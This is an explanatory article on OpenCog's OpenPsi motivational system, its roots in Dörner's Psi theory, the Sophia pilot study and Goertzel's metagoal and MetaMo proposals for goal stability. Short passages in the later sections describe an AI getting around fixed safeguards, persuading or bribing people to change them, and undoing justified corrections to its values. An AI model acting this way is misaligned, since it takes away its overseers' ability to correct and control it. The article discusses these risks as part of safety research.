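# OpenPsi: the motivational system of OpenCog and its role in setting an AGI's values

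## What is OpenPsi, and what does it take from Psi theory?

OpenPsi is the motivational system of OpenCog, an open-source framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad abilities comparable to or beyond a human's. It tracks an OpenCog agent's unmet needs, turns them into goals, and adjusts how the agent thinks while it pursues them. Most of its ideas come from Psi theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg to explain how needs, emotion and thought together regulate human action.

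It addresses the question of where an autonomous agent's goals come from. A route planner gets its goal from the person who types in a destination, but an agent that has to look after itself for months in an unfamiliar environment needs its own source of goals and a way to drop one goal when another becomes more pressing. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, call motivation "one of the hardest problems in AGI system design". They add that most conversational agents built on large language models have no explicit machinery for it, so whatever resembles motivation is implicit in prompts and fine-tuning. In the Psi tradition, the designer fixes a short list of needs, and the agent learns which goals serve them.

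Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind most of this work, is now at SingularityNET, a project to build an open market for AI services. OpenCog began in 2008 with the release of source code from his earlier proprietary system, the Novamente Cognition Engine. OpenCog's core is the AtomSpace, a graph database that holds the agent's knowledge. Separate programs for reasoning, learning and attention all operate on it. A rebuilt successor is called OpenCog Hyperon.

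CogPrime is Goertzel's design for a complete AGI on top of this framework, and developers have implemented only part of the design. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) argued qualitatively that a finished CogPrime would reach human-level general intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a reasonably rich, human-like world.

### From a demand to a motive

Psi theory starts from demands, which are things the agent must keep within a target range, such as energy, company or certainty. Dörner and the more recent OpenPsi papers usually call them "needs". In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) list five: the existential needs of thirst, hunger and pain avoidance; sexuality; affiliation, or belonging to a group; certainty, the need for a predictable environment; and competence, the need to be able to cope with it.

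Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who turned Psi theory into an AI architecture named MicroPsi, sorts the list differently. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) divides the demands into physiological ones (food, water, bodily integrity), social ones (affiliation and legitimacy) and cognitive ones (competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetics). External legitimacy is acceptance by the group. Internal legitimacy, which Bach calls "honor", is conformity to social norms that the agent has made its own, and is the nearest thing to a conscience in the scheme. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* (2018), a psychological study of sunk costs, counts the need for power, control or autonomy as part of competence.

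Imagine a traveller who arrives hungry in a city she does not know, with a dead phone and signs in a script she cannot read. Her body deals with a small shortfall of energy on its own, by drawing on reserves. Detje, in *PSI plays "island"* (1999), places the start of motivation at the point where this internal regulation can no longer restore equilibrium. An urge then appears. An urge is the signal that a demand is out of range, and it is stronger when the gap is wider or the demand more important. Mikeda and Goertzel write it as

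*urge = ω · φ(target − current level)*

where ω is the weight of that particular demand and φ is a curve, for example an S-shaped one. With such a curve a slight hunger hardly registers and a severe one presses sharply.

Because urges measure distance from a target, the system is homeostatic. It tries to keep several quantities within an acceptable range rather than make any of them as large as possible. Once the traveller has eaten, the food urge fades and more food is no longer attractive. A utility maximiser, by contrast, always picks the action with the highest expected value on one fixed scale, so if that scale rewards more food without limit, it has no built-in reason to stop seeking food.

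An agent has to learn how to satisfy its urges. Hunger, for example, is a gap between a demand's current level and its target, and people have to learn that eating at a restaurant will reduce it. The agent learns from changes in the demand. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012), movement of a demand towards its target produces a pleasure signal, and movement away produces a displeasure signal. These signals link the urge to the agent's current situation. Situations that satisfied the demand become goals, and situations that frustrated it become things to avoid.

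The agent keeps a running record of recent situations, called its protocol memory. When an event satisfies an urge, a pleasure signal strengthens the links between the steps that led to it, working backwards from the event. In his slides, Bach calls this chain of steps the plan. A motive is an urge joined to a goal situation. Our traveller's motive is hunger plus the learned picture of a table with a plate on it, and the plan is the remembered sequence of walking, finding a doorway and ordering.

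She cannot predict the streets, so her need for certainty is also unmet, and each wrong turning lowers her competence. According to Güss and colleagues, the competence need becomes active whenever any other need does, so hunger alone is enough to activate it. Only one motive can steer her at a time, and in Psi theory it is chosen by expectancy (the estimated chance of success) and value (the strength of the need). Suppose, for illustration, that her hunger urge is 0.8 and her chance of finding food by wandering is 0.3, while her certainty urge is 0.5 and her chance of getting directions from a passer-by is 0.7. The products are 0.24 for hunger and 0.35 for certainty, so she asks the way first, even though her hunger urge is stronger. If the directions raise her chance of finding food to 0.8, hunger scores 0.64 and becomes the dominant motive.

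Every goal therefore traces back to at least one hard-wired demand, but the agent can learn the goals themselves. According to Bach, this makes goals flexible while behaviour still suits the organism. His list of demands does not include survival, but an agent that reliably seeks food, avoids injury and escapes danger pursues survival implicitly.

### Modulators and emotion

Demands settle what the agent pursues. A second set of variables, the modulators, settles how it goes about it. A modulator is a global setting that changes how the agent perceives, remembers, plans and acts without changing its goals. The classic version of the theory has four:

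| Modulator | What it sets | In the hungry, anxious traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Readiness to act, and speed | High, because several urges are strong at once |
| Resolution level | How much detail goes into perception, recall and planning | Low: she takes in few options and few details |
| Selection threshold | How far a rival motive must exceed the current one before it takes over | Hunger raises it; repeated failure lowers it, and she starts to dither |
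| Sampling rate, or securing threshold | How often the agent checks its surroundings | Uncertainty makes her look round more; a pressing goal makes her look round less |

The settings depend on the demands. Dörner's basic pattern is that arousal rises and the resolution level falls as needs grow. This helps when a quick, rough response is better than a slow, careful one, but it also has a drawback, which Güss and colleagues illustrate with a participant in a computer simulation who had to direct fire engines and helicopters against forest fires while thinking aloud. As the fires spread and the controls failed to respond, he said that the water supply was "making me mad" and that he was in big trouble. They interpret this as a frustrated need for competence, with rising arousal and a less thorough search for alternatives. They predict that people in this state will follow a single line of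 thought and neglect side effects and long-term consequences.

Psi theory treats an emotion as a configuration of the modulators, together with pleasure or distress and the agent's current estimate of its own competence and certainty. It has no separate emotion module. Dörner and Starker explain anger this way in *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (2004). A sudden drop in competence raises arousal and lowers the resolution level. The agent then recalls only some of its possible actions, plans roughly and does something swift and risky, and an observer calls this anger. Our traveller's anxiety is likewise a combination of strong urges, low certainty, falling competence and restless checking. Directed emotions, such as fear of a particular dog, arise when the agent ties a demand to a particular object or situation. On this view, an engineer who wants an agent with emotions builds one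 whose demands vary its thinking in these ways, instead of programming each emotion separately.

### What MicroPsi added

Bach criticized the best-known cognitive architectures, Soar and ACT-R, for tending to treat cognition as an isolated ability to solve problems. He took Psi theory as the alternative and put it in a form that other programmers could build on. The first MicroPsi, from 2003 to 2007, was a toolkit for simulating agents in virtual worlds, with extensions for evolutionary simulation and robot control. MicroPsi 2 followed in 2012 on a lighter software base, with Minecraft as an optional environment. Both use node nets, a network format that MicroPsi's *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness* describes as a single representation for plans, control structures, sensory schemas and neural networks.

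Bach also reworked the motivational part. Later versions of MicroPsi have a longer list of social needs, including nurturing, the need to reduce another agent's suffering. They also separate the strength of an urge from its urgency, which depends on how little time remains to satisfy it. In Dörner's scheme, strong needs go with coarse thought. In the later MicroPsi formulation, which Mikeda and Goertzel adopt, a strong need with plenty of time raises the resolution level of thought, and only urgency lowers it. For example, a student studies closely for an important exam three months away but skims when only ten minutes remain.

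Each need also has its own parameters for how fast it decays and how strongly success or failure affects it. Bach used such differences to model personality, hypothesizing that the mechanisms behind personality are mainly motivational. For example, an agent that weights affiliation heavily and competence lightly behaves agreeably.

### How far the theory has been tested

The main tests of Psi theory used a computer game, "Island". The player steers a robot around an island, finds it food and water, protects it from damage and collects as many lumps of fuel as possible. A human player controls the robot from outside, while the Psi program plays as the robot and has the robot's needs.

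Detje compared 29 people, who played for an hour, with 19 runs of the program. The two groups were close on the main measures of success. People visited an average of 31 of the 45 locations and collected 39 of the 80 lumps of fuel, while the program visited 29 locations and collected 42 lumps. Detje also reported plainly that their tactics differed. The program moved from place to place much more and handled objects much less, while people preferred to explore what they could already see. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that people and the program reach them by the same mechanism.

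Dörner and Starker also varied the program's "personality", meaning parameters such as how steeply arousal climbs when a need grows. Over two hours of play, they compared 20 people with 20 such Psis on eight measures of behaviour, including places visited, failed moves and breakdowns of the robot. They report a canonical correlation of .88 between the two groups. This high figure deserves some caution because canonical correlation uses whichever weighting of two sets of measures makes them agree best, so it overstates agreement in small samples. Dörner and Starker's two-page paper also does not explain how they matched individual people to individual Psis.

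Dörner and Starker's second experiment tested more directly whether modulators help. They froze arousal and resolution level at a medium value in the same 20 Psis. The frozen agents broke down more often and collected far less fuel, and six of the eight measures differed significantly. Katrin Hille had obtained a similar result with a forerunner of the program. Nothing else changed between the two groups, so the result supports the claim that adjusting one's style of thought to the situation helps in an environment like the island. But a fixed medium setting is a fairly weak baseline. Dörner and Starker did not try other constant values, so some of the gap may come from a poor choice of constant.

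There is much less evidence for Psi theory outside its emotion model. The theory also covers perception, memory, planning and language, but most of its predictions there are qualitative. The motivational predictions of Güss and colleagues are qualitative too. For example, they predict that a strong need for certainty goes with a strong need for competence, but not how strong the link should be. Their fire-fighting transcript comes from one participant and showed no trace of the existential, sexual or affiliation needs. Detje later built a need for affiliation into the program and experimented with it, in *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI*. The theory also has many free parameters, which make it easier to fit to data and harder to refute. Its supporters have been fairly modest about how well it is supported. Dörner and Güss, in *PSI* (2013), claim "some evidence for the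 validity of the theory". Frank Ritter, the series editor of Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009), wrote that the book's models are "not presented as validated cognitive models" and called them theoretical explorations.

These gaps matter less to an AGI designer than to a psychologist, because a motivational system can work well in a machine even if people are built differently. The frozen-modulator experiment is relevant whether or not human anger works as Dörner describes. But the gaps do mean that nobody should treat OpenPsi as a copy of human motivation with the same track record.

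### What OpenCog borrowed

In 2011 Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller proposed putting the Psi model into OpenCog and named the result OpenPsi. They acknowledged that Dörner's theory and OpenCog use very different vocabularies, but judged the two conceptually compatible. Similarities in their basic structures help explain this judgement. In Psi theory, the basic unit of a plan is a triplet: a situation, an action, and the situation the agent expects afterwards. CogPrime's basic rule, the cognitive schematic, also has three parts: in this context, this procedure will achieve this goal, with some probability. A Psi motive can therefore supply the goal, and OpenCog's reasoning can look for the procedure. The judgement of compatibility was theoretical, but the team was already using OpenPsi to control characters in a game world, and Cai's doctoral thesis of the same year explored the implementation.

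OpenCog took the demands, the urges and the modulators, along with the idea that emotions arise from them. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues say in *OpenPsi* (2013) that they formalised only part of Dörner's theory and borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi. Psi theory also covers knowledge representation and perception, using networks of linked nodes. OpenCog did not need a second memory, because it already had the AtomSpace and its own methods of inference for that work. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an account of the successor system, still endorses this line of development while calling it "in some ways crude and oversimplified". It adds that giving an AGI rough analogues of human emotions is desirable only for some kinds of system.

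The island experiments also provide only limited evidence about OpenPsi, because it borrows only part of Psi theory. Dörner's group tested demands and modulators inside a program with Psi's own perception and memory. In OpenCog, the same kind of variables have to steer a different reasoning system, and how well they do so has to be tested separately.

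## How does OpenPsi get from a demand to an action, and did it work when built?

OpenPsi runs in a repeating cycle: it measures each demand, checks which ones are out of range, adjusts the modulators, divides attention among the goals that could help, runs a procedure and records how well it worked. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) gives the fullest account of this cycle. It describes the complete CogPrime design, including parts that the developers had not yet programmed.

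### From a demand to a goal

Each demand is a node in the AtomSpace, with a small attached program that recomputes its value at every step. For a young game character, the book's example demands are alertness, perceived novelty, internal novelty, reward from teachers, and social stimulus. A designer can add hunger and thirst to make the character more like a dog.

Every demand has a matching top-level goal, which Goertzel and colleagues call an "Ubergoal" and treat as the equivalent of Psi's urge. The goal for novelty, for instance, is to experience and learn new things, now and in the future. An Ubergoal's truth value measures how well the agent has satisfied the demand, usually averaged over some period. A separate number, short-term importance, measures the goal's urgency, which for novelty stays at zero until the agent's world becomes monotonous. A long-term importance value keeps the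 goal in memory in the meantime.

The averaging period affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent wants to please Bob, who likes surprising block structures. It can build something for him now, or practise basic skills that bore Bob today but let it surprise him far more next month. Goertzel and colleagues suggest giving the agent short-term and long-term versions of the same goal, but concede that there is no easy way to balance the two.

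The other Psi terms also have counterparts in OpenCog:

| Psi theory | OpenCog | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A node whose value a program recomputes at each step | Perceived novelty |
| Urge | An Ubergoal and its short-term importance | "Experience and learn new things" |
| Motive selection | The flow of importance from goals to subgoals | From "get reward from teachers" to "get reward from Bob" |
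| Action selection | The choice of a procedure to run | A procedure that copies a remembered picture in blocks |
| Planning | Probabilistic inference and program search | Working out how to stack a pyramid layer by layer |
| Pleasure | A comparison of actual with expected satisfaction | Bob is more pleased than the agent expected |

### Subgoals and the economy of attention

An agent needs subgoals to act on a goal such as "get reward from teachers". CogPrime finds them with Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's system for reasoning with uncertain knowledge, which searches for conditions that make an existing goal more likely to be met. If the agent notices that its need for novelty falls whenever Bob hands it a picture, "Bob gives me a picture" becomes a subgoal. Subgoals can also have subgoals. When a visitor arrives with a bag of toys, an agent that wants to build surprising structures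 may form the subgoal of asking for a new toy.

A system that reasons like this soon has far more goals than it can pursue. CogPrime rations attention with an artificial currency. The book defines the short-term importance of any item *A* in memory as

*STI(A) = P(A will be useful in the near future)*

and the software treats this quantity as money. It funds the Ubergoals, giving more to those that matter more. An Ubergoal's funds then back promises of payment to its subgoals, which can back promises to their own subgoals in turn. Running a procedure costs currency, and at that point the software has to convert a promise into real money.

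Suppose the goal of playing fetch has ten units of currency. If two procedures would each achieve the goal, the software promises ten units to both, even though only ten are available. It pays whichever procedure claims them first and cancels the other promise. But fetch requires the agent to get the ball and then deliver it, so those two subgoals together may claim at most ten units.

Goertzel and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. An agent may infer that a subgoal serves an Ubergoal, forget why, and keep giving attention to the subgoal after the reason no longer holds and it no longer helps meet any demand. An agent may also neglect a difficult Ubergoal because the others are easier to satisfy. They expect suitable parameter settings to prevent both problems, but they don't specify any settings or report any tests.

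### Choosing what to do

The link between goals and behaviour is the cognitive schematic, which the developers write as

*Context ∧ Procedure → Goal ⟨p⟩*

The probability *p* comes with a second number, the confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports it. In one schematic from the book, if Bob has told the agent to do something and the agent does it, Bob will be pleased, with strength 0.9 and confidence 0.9. The agent can get these numbers from remembered episodes with Bob, or infer them from what Bob has said about himself or by analogy with people like him.

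To choose a goal, CogPrime weighs the attention promised to it against its feasibility, a record of how likely the agent is to achieve it at various levels of effort. To choose a procedure for that goal, it weighs the probability of success against the resources required. The choice also depends on the time available. An agent that wants to surprise Bob and has plenty of time might search its memory for structures he has seen before, while an agent in a hurry might start building the base of something large.

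The modulators bias these choices. Higher activation gives extra currency to procedures that involve physical action or finish quickly. The resolution level works much as it does in Psi theory, and the selection threshold gives extra currency to the goals that were richest in the previous cycle. CogPrime's fourth modulator, certainty, sets how willing the agent is to accept doubtful conclusions. Goertzel and colleagues suggest scoring candidate conclusions by

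*strength^p × confidence^(2−p)*

where the modulator sets the exponent *p*, a different quantity from the probability in the schematic. Take a conclusion with strength 0.9 and confidence 0.3, and a rival with strength 0.6 and confidence 0.8. At *p* = 1 the well-supported rival wins, by 0.48 to 0.27. At *p* = 1.8 the bolder conclusion wins, by 0.65 to 0.38. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the agent's mood, so to speak, has changed.

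### A simplified example: the virtual dog

CogPrime's virtual dog can illustrate the whole cycle, with invented numbers and a single multiplication in place of the economy of attention. The dog's urge for food is 0.6 and its urge for company is 0.5. It has learned that begging yields food with probability 0.5 and that fetching a ball pleases its owner with probability 0.9. Begging scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and fetching scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the dog fetches.

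If the food urge then rises to 0.95, begging scores 0.475 and narrowly beats fetching. The selection threshold is meant to stop the dog from switching activities at every narrow win. With a bonus of 0.1 for the current goal, fetching scores 0.55 and the dog carries on. Hunger alone can never interrupt the game with this bonus, since even a food urge of 1 gives begging only 0.5. The dog turns to food once the game has partly satisfied its need for company. When the urge for company has fallen to 0.4, fetching scores 0.36 plus the bonus, or 0.46, and begging wins. The threshold therefore has to suit the demands, because this dog would go hungry if its urge for company did not fall during play.

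Learning changes the probabilities. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes reinforcement in OpenCog as updating the truth values of these context-procedure-goal rules. Suppose the 0.5 for begging comes from five successes in ten attempts. One more failure lowers it to about 0.45. At a food urge of 0.95, begging then scores 0.43, and the dog prefers to fetch even without a bonus.

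The dog also needs an overall measure of how well things are going. CogPrime's pleasure value compares the satisfaction of the Ubergoals with what the agent expected, so a meal that the dog fully expected would add little. To combine several Ubergoals, Goertzel and colleagues mention power averages, which raise each satisfaction level to some power, average the results and take the corresponding root. With company at 0.9 and food at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5. A power of 2 gives more weight to the higher score and produces 0.64, while a power of −1 gives more weight to the lower score and produces 0.18, so the hungry dog counts as badly off. The choice of formula therefore determines how far plenty of one thing can make up for a lack of another. Goertzel and colleagues say that different formulas could also produce different "personalities".

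### The game characters

In 2007 and 2008, before OpenPsi existed, the OpenCog team used an early OpenCog variant, the OpenPetBrain, to control virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reinforcement, answered simple commands and explored their world. Goertzel wrote that their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. Hand-written rules gave these early dogs their personalities, and OpenPsi later took over that role.

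By 2011 OpenPsi was controlling a virtual dog. The developers, who had also built the older rule-based system, judged informally that OpenPsi made it easier to produce realistic-seeming motivation and emotion. They also admitted that OpenPsi's contribution was hard to measure, because what counts is how intelligently the whole agent behaves.

The published experiments focused on emotion. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) simulated an agent whose emotions arose from its interaction with its environment. They compared how these emotions developed with Lewis's dynamic theory, in which an emotional episode is triggered, intensifies through feedback and then settles. They reported "hints" of all three phases.

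In a second paper, *OpenPsi* (2013), Cai and colleagues used the model to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft and ran it through three scenarios. They judged that the emotions that emerged fitted the circumstances "quite well", and they reported evidence of Lewis's phases, of which the earlier paper had reported only hints.

These results show that the model ran and produced plausible emotional states. They are weaker evidence that it resembles human emotion, because urges, modulators and behaviour form a feedback loop, and many such loops build up and then settle. The results also don't show whether OpenPsi made the robot better at looking after itself. Dörner and Starker tested something similar on their island by freezing the modulators and comparing the agents' performance. Cai and colleagues mention no such comparison in the summaries of their two papers.

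In his 2012 overview, Goertzel listed larger goals that the team was working toward for the game characters. For example, a character would watch another build steps to reach a high object, then work out that steps, a ladder or a tall friend might help elsewhere. He reported no results for these goals.

### Sophia and the "loving" robot

The team next turned to robots. It had already tried OpenCog on a small humanoid, the Nao, in 2009 and 2010, but Goertzel called the connection between OpenCog and the robot's perception and movement "extremely simplistic". The team had a more prominent opportunity at Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia. In *Goertzel CV May 2021*, Goertzel (2021) lists himself as the company's chief scientist from 2014 to 2019. *OpenCog Hyperon* reports that, for humanoid robots and avatars, the developers connected the Psi-based model with psychologist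 Klaus Scherer's component process model, which explains emotions through a person's successive appraisals of an event.

*Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-documented trial, a pilot study from September 2017 in which the robot Sophia led ten people in Hong Kong through conversation, meditation and relaxation exercises. Sophia ran on ChatScript (a tool for writing scripted dialogue), the OpenCog engine, other specialised software and a new OpenCog model of motivation and emotion. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot. The researchers gave participants questionnaires on love, mood and resilience before and after, recorded their heartbeats throughout, and filmed the sessions so that independent coders could rate their emotions.

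In the preliminary analysis, participants reported more loving feelings and a more pleasant mood, and their heart rates fell. Their self-rated arousal did not change, which reassured the researchers because people who were just trying to please them might have reported improvement on everything. But participants who had just meditated with a friendly robot could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for, and the researchers probably weren't hoping for higher arousal.

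The study had no matched controls, and the researchers called the results "preliminary and inconclusive". It offers even less evidence about OpenPsi, since guided relaxation may slow the heart whoever leads it. The night before the last three sessions, the team also programmed Sophia to copy people's blinks, and those three participants reported the strongest connection. In one of those sessions, a fault left Sophia silent for eight minutes. The participant sat with his eyes closed, and Sophia, copying him, closed hers. He later described a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that it might have been less profound if the robot had not malfunctioned.

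None of these tests concerned ethical behaviour. The game experiments examined emotion, and the Sophia pilot measured how people felt after a largely guided conversation. Neither tested what an OpenPsi agent does when satisfying its own demands would harm someone else.

### The developers' own verdict

In a discussion on the code-hosting site GitHub, *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand*, CICS-Oleg (2018) reported that OpenPsi's example programs called functions that no longer existed. Linas Vepstas, a long-standing OpenCog developer, explained that the examples had not been updated to match changes in the code, then described what he saw as the deeper problem.

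Vepstas thought OpenPsi contained both a general planner, which works out what steps lead to a goal, and a model of human psychology, which works out what goals someone should have if, say, they feel happy. He said that the two were "tangled with one another" and that he and others had tried to separate them but had not finished. He called the psychological model "very naive".

He also complained that the planner could not yet select sequences of rules containing variables that had to match from one rule to the next. In a game of fetch, for example, "get the ball" and "deliver the ball" only make a plan if both refer to the same ball. Another developer replied that OpenCog's general rule engine could handle this, and Vepstas partly agreed, adding that OpenPsi only needed to select rules, not chain them together.

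Vepstas also complained about the difficulty of serving several demands at once. A robot can stand on one leg and rub its belly, because the two actions use different parts of the body, but raising a hand while scratching a knee is harder. The 2013 book had assigned this problem to a component that would choose procedures that could run together without interfering, but five years later Vepstas still listed it as difficult.

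The developer amebel, whom Vepstas calls Amen, disagreed that the code was tangled. He replied that it was already in two modules, one for selecting rules and one for the "dynamics" of modulators and emotion. He thought the names caused the confusion, and suggested calling the first module "goal-oriented action planning", a term from the games industry, and replacing the word "demand" with "goal". These changes would have removed much of the Psi vocabulary from the module that chose actions. That module had a practical use by then, since OpenCog's dialogue system, Ghost, used OpenPsi's format for its rules.

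Vepstas returned to the question in November. He wrote that the developers should move the dynamics elsewhere if the rule selector could really run without them, and that otherwise the two were not yet separate. He added that the code's concept of emotion was incorrect and that he knew of no adequate documentation explaining what OpenPsi was, how it worked, what problems it solved or how to use it. He called the existing description "inaccurate in 120 different ways" and recognised it as his own, written long before.

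## How does the version of 2025 and 2026 work?

The developers of OpenPsi's game characters chose the demands in advance, and the characters acted mostly by moving around. The newer work does not assume either of these conditions. Goertzel expects an AGI to rewrite its own software, including its goals, so he wants a motivational system that stays coherent as it does so. Many current agents act mainly through speech, and demands such as hunger and thirst are of little use to them.

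### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects four common safeguards that he thinks will not work for AI at or above human level: making part of the software unchangeable, adding guardrails to the motivational system, setting one AI to guard another, and having several AIs watch each other. An agent could find ways around a fixed part, or persuade or bribe someone to change it. Guardian AIs help only if their own motives are good. He also thinks human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for an exact copy of them to give an AGI coherent values.

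He proposes giving the agent a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. One version, goal stability, aims to make the changes die away. The other, moderated goal evolution, lets the goals keep changing at a limited pace. Goertzel writes the condition for goal stability as

*d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1*

where *G(t)* is the agent's set of goals at time *t*, *N* is an interval of time and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the goals moved by 1 unit in the last interval. They may move by less than 0.8 in the next interval, less than 0.64 in the one after, and so on. All the later changes together come to less than 4 units, however long the agent runs. In practice new experiences keep disturbing the goals, so Goertzel expects the changes to shrink to a small tremor and not to zero.

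He also argues that the whole agent would converge on one stable pattern of behaviour, wherever it started. He bases this on the contraction mapping theorem, which states that if a rule brings every pair of states closer together by a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads them all to the same point. But the metagoal only limits how fast a single agent changes, which is a weaker condition. For example, two agents' goals could start 10 units apart and shift in the same direction by 1 unit, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Both agents would obey the metagoal, but their goals would always stay 10 units apart. Convergence therefore needs a further assumption about how agents with different motivations develop.

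Goertzel calls his treatment semi-formal and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, noise might change the goals faster than the metagoal can stabilise them, the measure *d* might miss the differences that matter, or the agent might cycle among several sets of goals. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly revise themselves, contains a loose parallel to this cycling. In one mode, Google's Gemini returned every four or five levels to a handful of personas, such as "the Weaver" and "the Gardener", each of which criticised the one before it. These personas are self-descriptions, not goals, but they show that repeated self-revision does not always reach a stable state.

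In the more ambitious versions of the scheme, the agent may revise the metagoal and even the measure *d*. An agent that can redefine similarity could make a large change and call it small, so Goertzel requires each new measure to stay close to the old one, with the old one used to measure that closeness.

### MetaMo and its stability condition

SingularityNET released MetaMo in August 2025, according to PANews' *SingularityNET Launches MetaMo, an AGI Motivation System Framework* (2025). MetaMo is Lian and Goertzel's mathematical framework for the motivational systems of agents that may change their own goals and drives. As Mikeda and Goertzel summarise it, the agent's motivational state combines its goals with its modulators. In each cycle, the agent appraises what the situation means for that state, then decides what to do. Together, these steps form an update rule, *F*.

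This version has two "overgoals" above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours staying coherent, respecting safety limits and avoiding destabilising change, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. Individuation strengthens cautious modulator settings and transcendence strengthens exploratory ones. Mikeda and Goertzel expect an agent with only individuation to become rigid and useless, and one with only transcendence to become reckless and incoherent.

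The pair comes from the researcher Weaver's theory of "open-ended intelligence". In an earlier essay, *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel contrasted this theory with maximising expected reward, where an agent combines the evidence for and against an action into a single number. He wanted agents to keep both sides of the evidence and, if necessary, revise their definitions of the action and the reward.

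MetaMo requires the update rule to satisfy

*d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1*

where *x* and *y* are any two motivational states and *ε* is a small allowance. Take *c* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.05, and imagine two copies of an agent that receive the same inputs but start 1 unit apart. After one cycle they are at most 0.85 apart, after two cycles 0.73, and after ten about 0.33. The bound keeps falling towards *ε*/(1 − *c*), which is 0.25. If the copies start closer together than that, they may drift apart, but never by more than 0.25. A small disturbance therefore can't snowball. The calculation doesn't cover copies that have different experiences, though, and these could still grow apart.

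When *ε* is zero and the inputs stay the same, both copies end in exactly the same state. The update rule determines that state regardless of the copies' starting values, and MetaMo's condition doesn't ensure that the state is a good one. Suppose one number represents how much an agent cares about its users, and each cycle multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.02. This rule meets the condition with *ε* = 0. An agent that starts at 0.9 drops to 0.74, then 0.61, then 0.51, and approaches 0.1. Each change is a fifth smaller than the last, so the agent also obeys Goertzel's metagoal for any *c* above 0.8. Good starting values therefore offer little protection unless the update rule is also good.

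Goertzel's metagoals cover changes that an agent chooses. *Goals That Grow Back*, which he published in July 2026, extends the idea to damage and forgetting. Goertzel says that an agent "possesses" a goal, rather than merely storing it as a sentence in memory, if its memories and reasoning would rebuild a goal that steers its behaviour in much the same way after someone deleted the sentence. Drift from the goal stays below a fixed limit as long as repair keeps up with change and damage. For example, if change and damage move the agent 0.1 further from its goal in each round and repair then halves the distance, the agent never gets more than 0.2 away. If repair removes only a fixed 0.05 each round, the distance grows without limit.

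In Hyperon, repair has to compete with everything else for attention, as subgoals do in the original OpenPsi cycle. An attacker could therefore weaken a value without changing it directly, by depriving the repair process of attention. Goertzel proposes guaranteeing that process a minimum of resources. A commenter on the essay raised the harder problem that the measure registers any movement away from the current goal, whether damage or a justified correction, so an agent that firmly held a bad value could undo the correction.

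### Needs for a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel's June 2026 paper deals with the other problem, agents that act by talking. They replace bodily needs with needs for competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (rapport with a particular person), legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. As in OpenPsi, the agent aims to keep each need within a target band rather than, for example, "maximize nurturing forever".

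The paper is inconsistent about how to measure these needs. The urge formula subtracts *n* from the target, but the text calls *n* a deficit. If the target were 0.8, a deficit of 0.5 would give a gap of 0.3, and a deficit of 0.7 would give a gap of only 0.1, so the urge would weaken as the need grew. The formula makes sense only if *n* is the current level of the need. The paper's worked example fits this reading, since it counts a rise in *n* as success.

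The example is a hypothetical session with CompanionAgent, which guides people through reflection and meditation. A student arrives in distress. The agent's needs set six modulators, without any reasoning about the situation:

| Modulator | What it sets | What it depends on | With the distressed student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasant or unpleasant tone of thought | Balance of pleasure and pain signals | Warm |
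| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Sum of all the urges | High |
| Dominance | Tendency to approach or avoid | Expected reward and current competence | Moderate |
| Resolution level | Detail of perception, memory and planning | Strength of the urges minus their urgency | Elevated |
| Focus | How firmly the agent keeps its current goal | Strength and urgency of that goal | Moderate |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to its own thoughts | Whether the needs call for outside or inside action | High |

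Valence and dominance are additions to the classic Psi set, and focus absorbs the old sampling rate. The whole cycle has ten stages:

1. **Perception:** the agent picks out signs of distress and recalls recent sessions.
2. **Need estimation:** its urges for nurturing, affinity and competence rise sharply.
3. **Cognitive modulation:** these urges set the modulators as shown above.
4. **Feeling:** the agent labels its resulting state "concern".
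5. **Appraisal:** it classifies the situation as distress combined with emotional openness.
6. **Candidate generation:** with help from logical inference, memory and a language model, it lists possible actions, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent.
7. **Scoring and selection:** it chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing.
8. **Execution:** it turns this choice into words.
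9. **Outcome evaluation:** the student responds well, so the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.
10. **Governor blending:** MetaMo limits how far the agent's motivational state moves before the next turn.

In this scheme, a feeling describes the agent's state before an action, and an emotion labels the outcome afterwards, in this case something like relief. Earlier versions of the theory used "emotion" for the state itself.

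The same cycle can produce quite different behaviour. ResearchAgent, the other example in the paper, gives more weight to competence and curiosity and less to nurturing. If someone asks it for a summary of the literature on memory consolidation during sleep, the breadth of the request raises its need to reduce uncertainty, so it asks a clarifying question before searching.

Stage 7 blends two ways of deciding. A fast path responds to the most pressing need, while a slow path compares the candidates against all the goals. The agent calculates its preference for an action as

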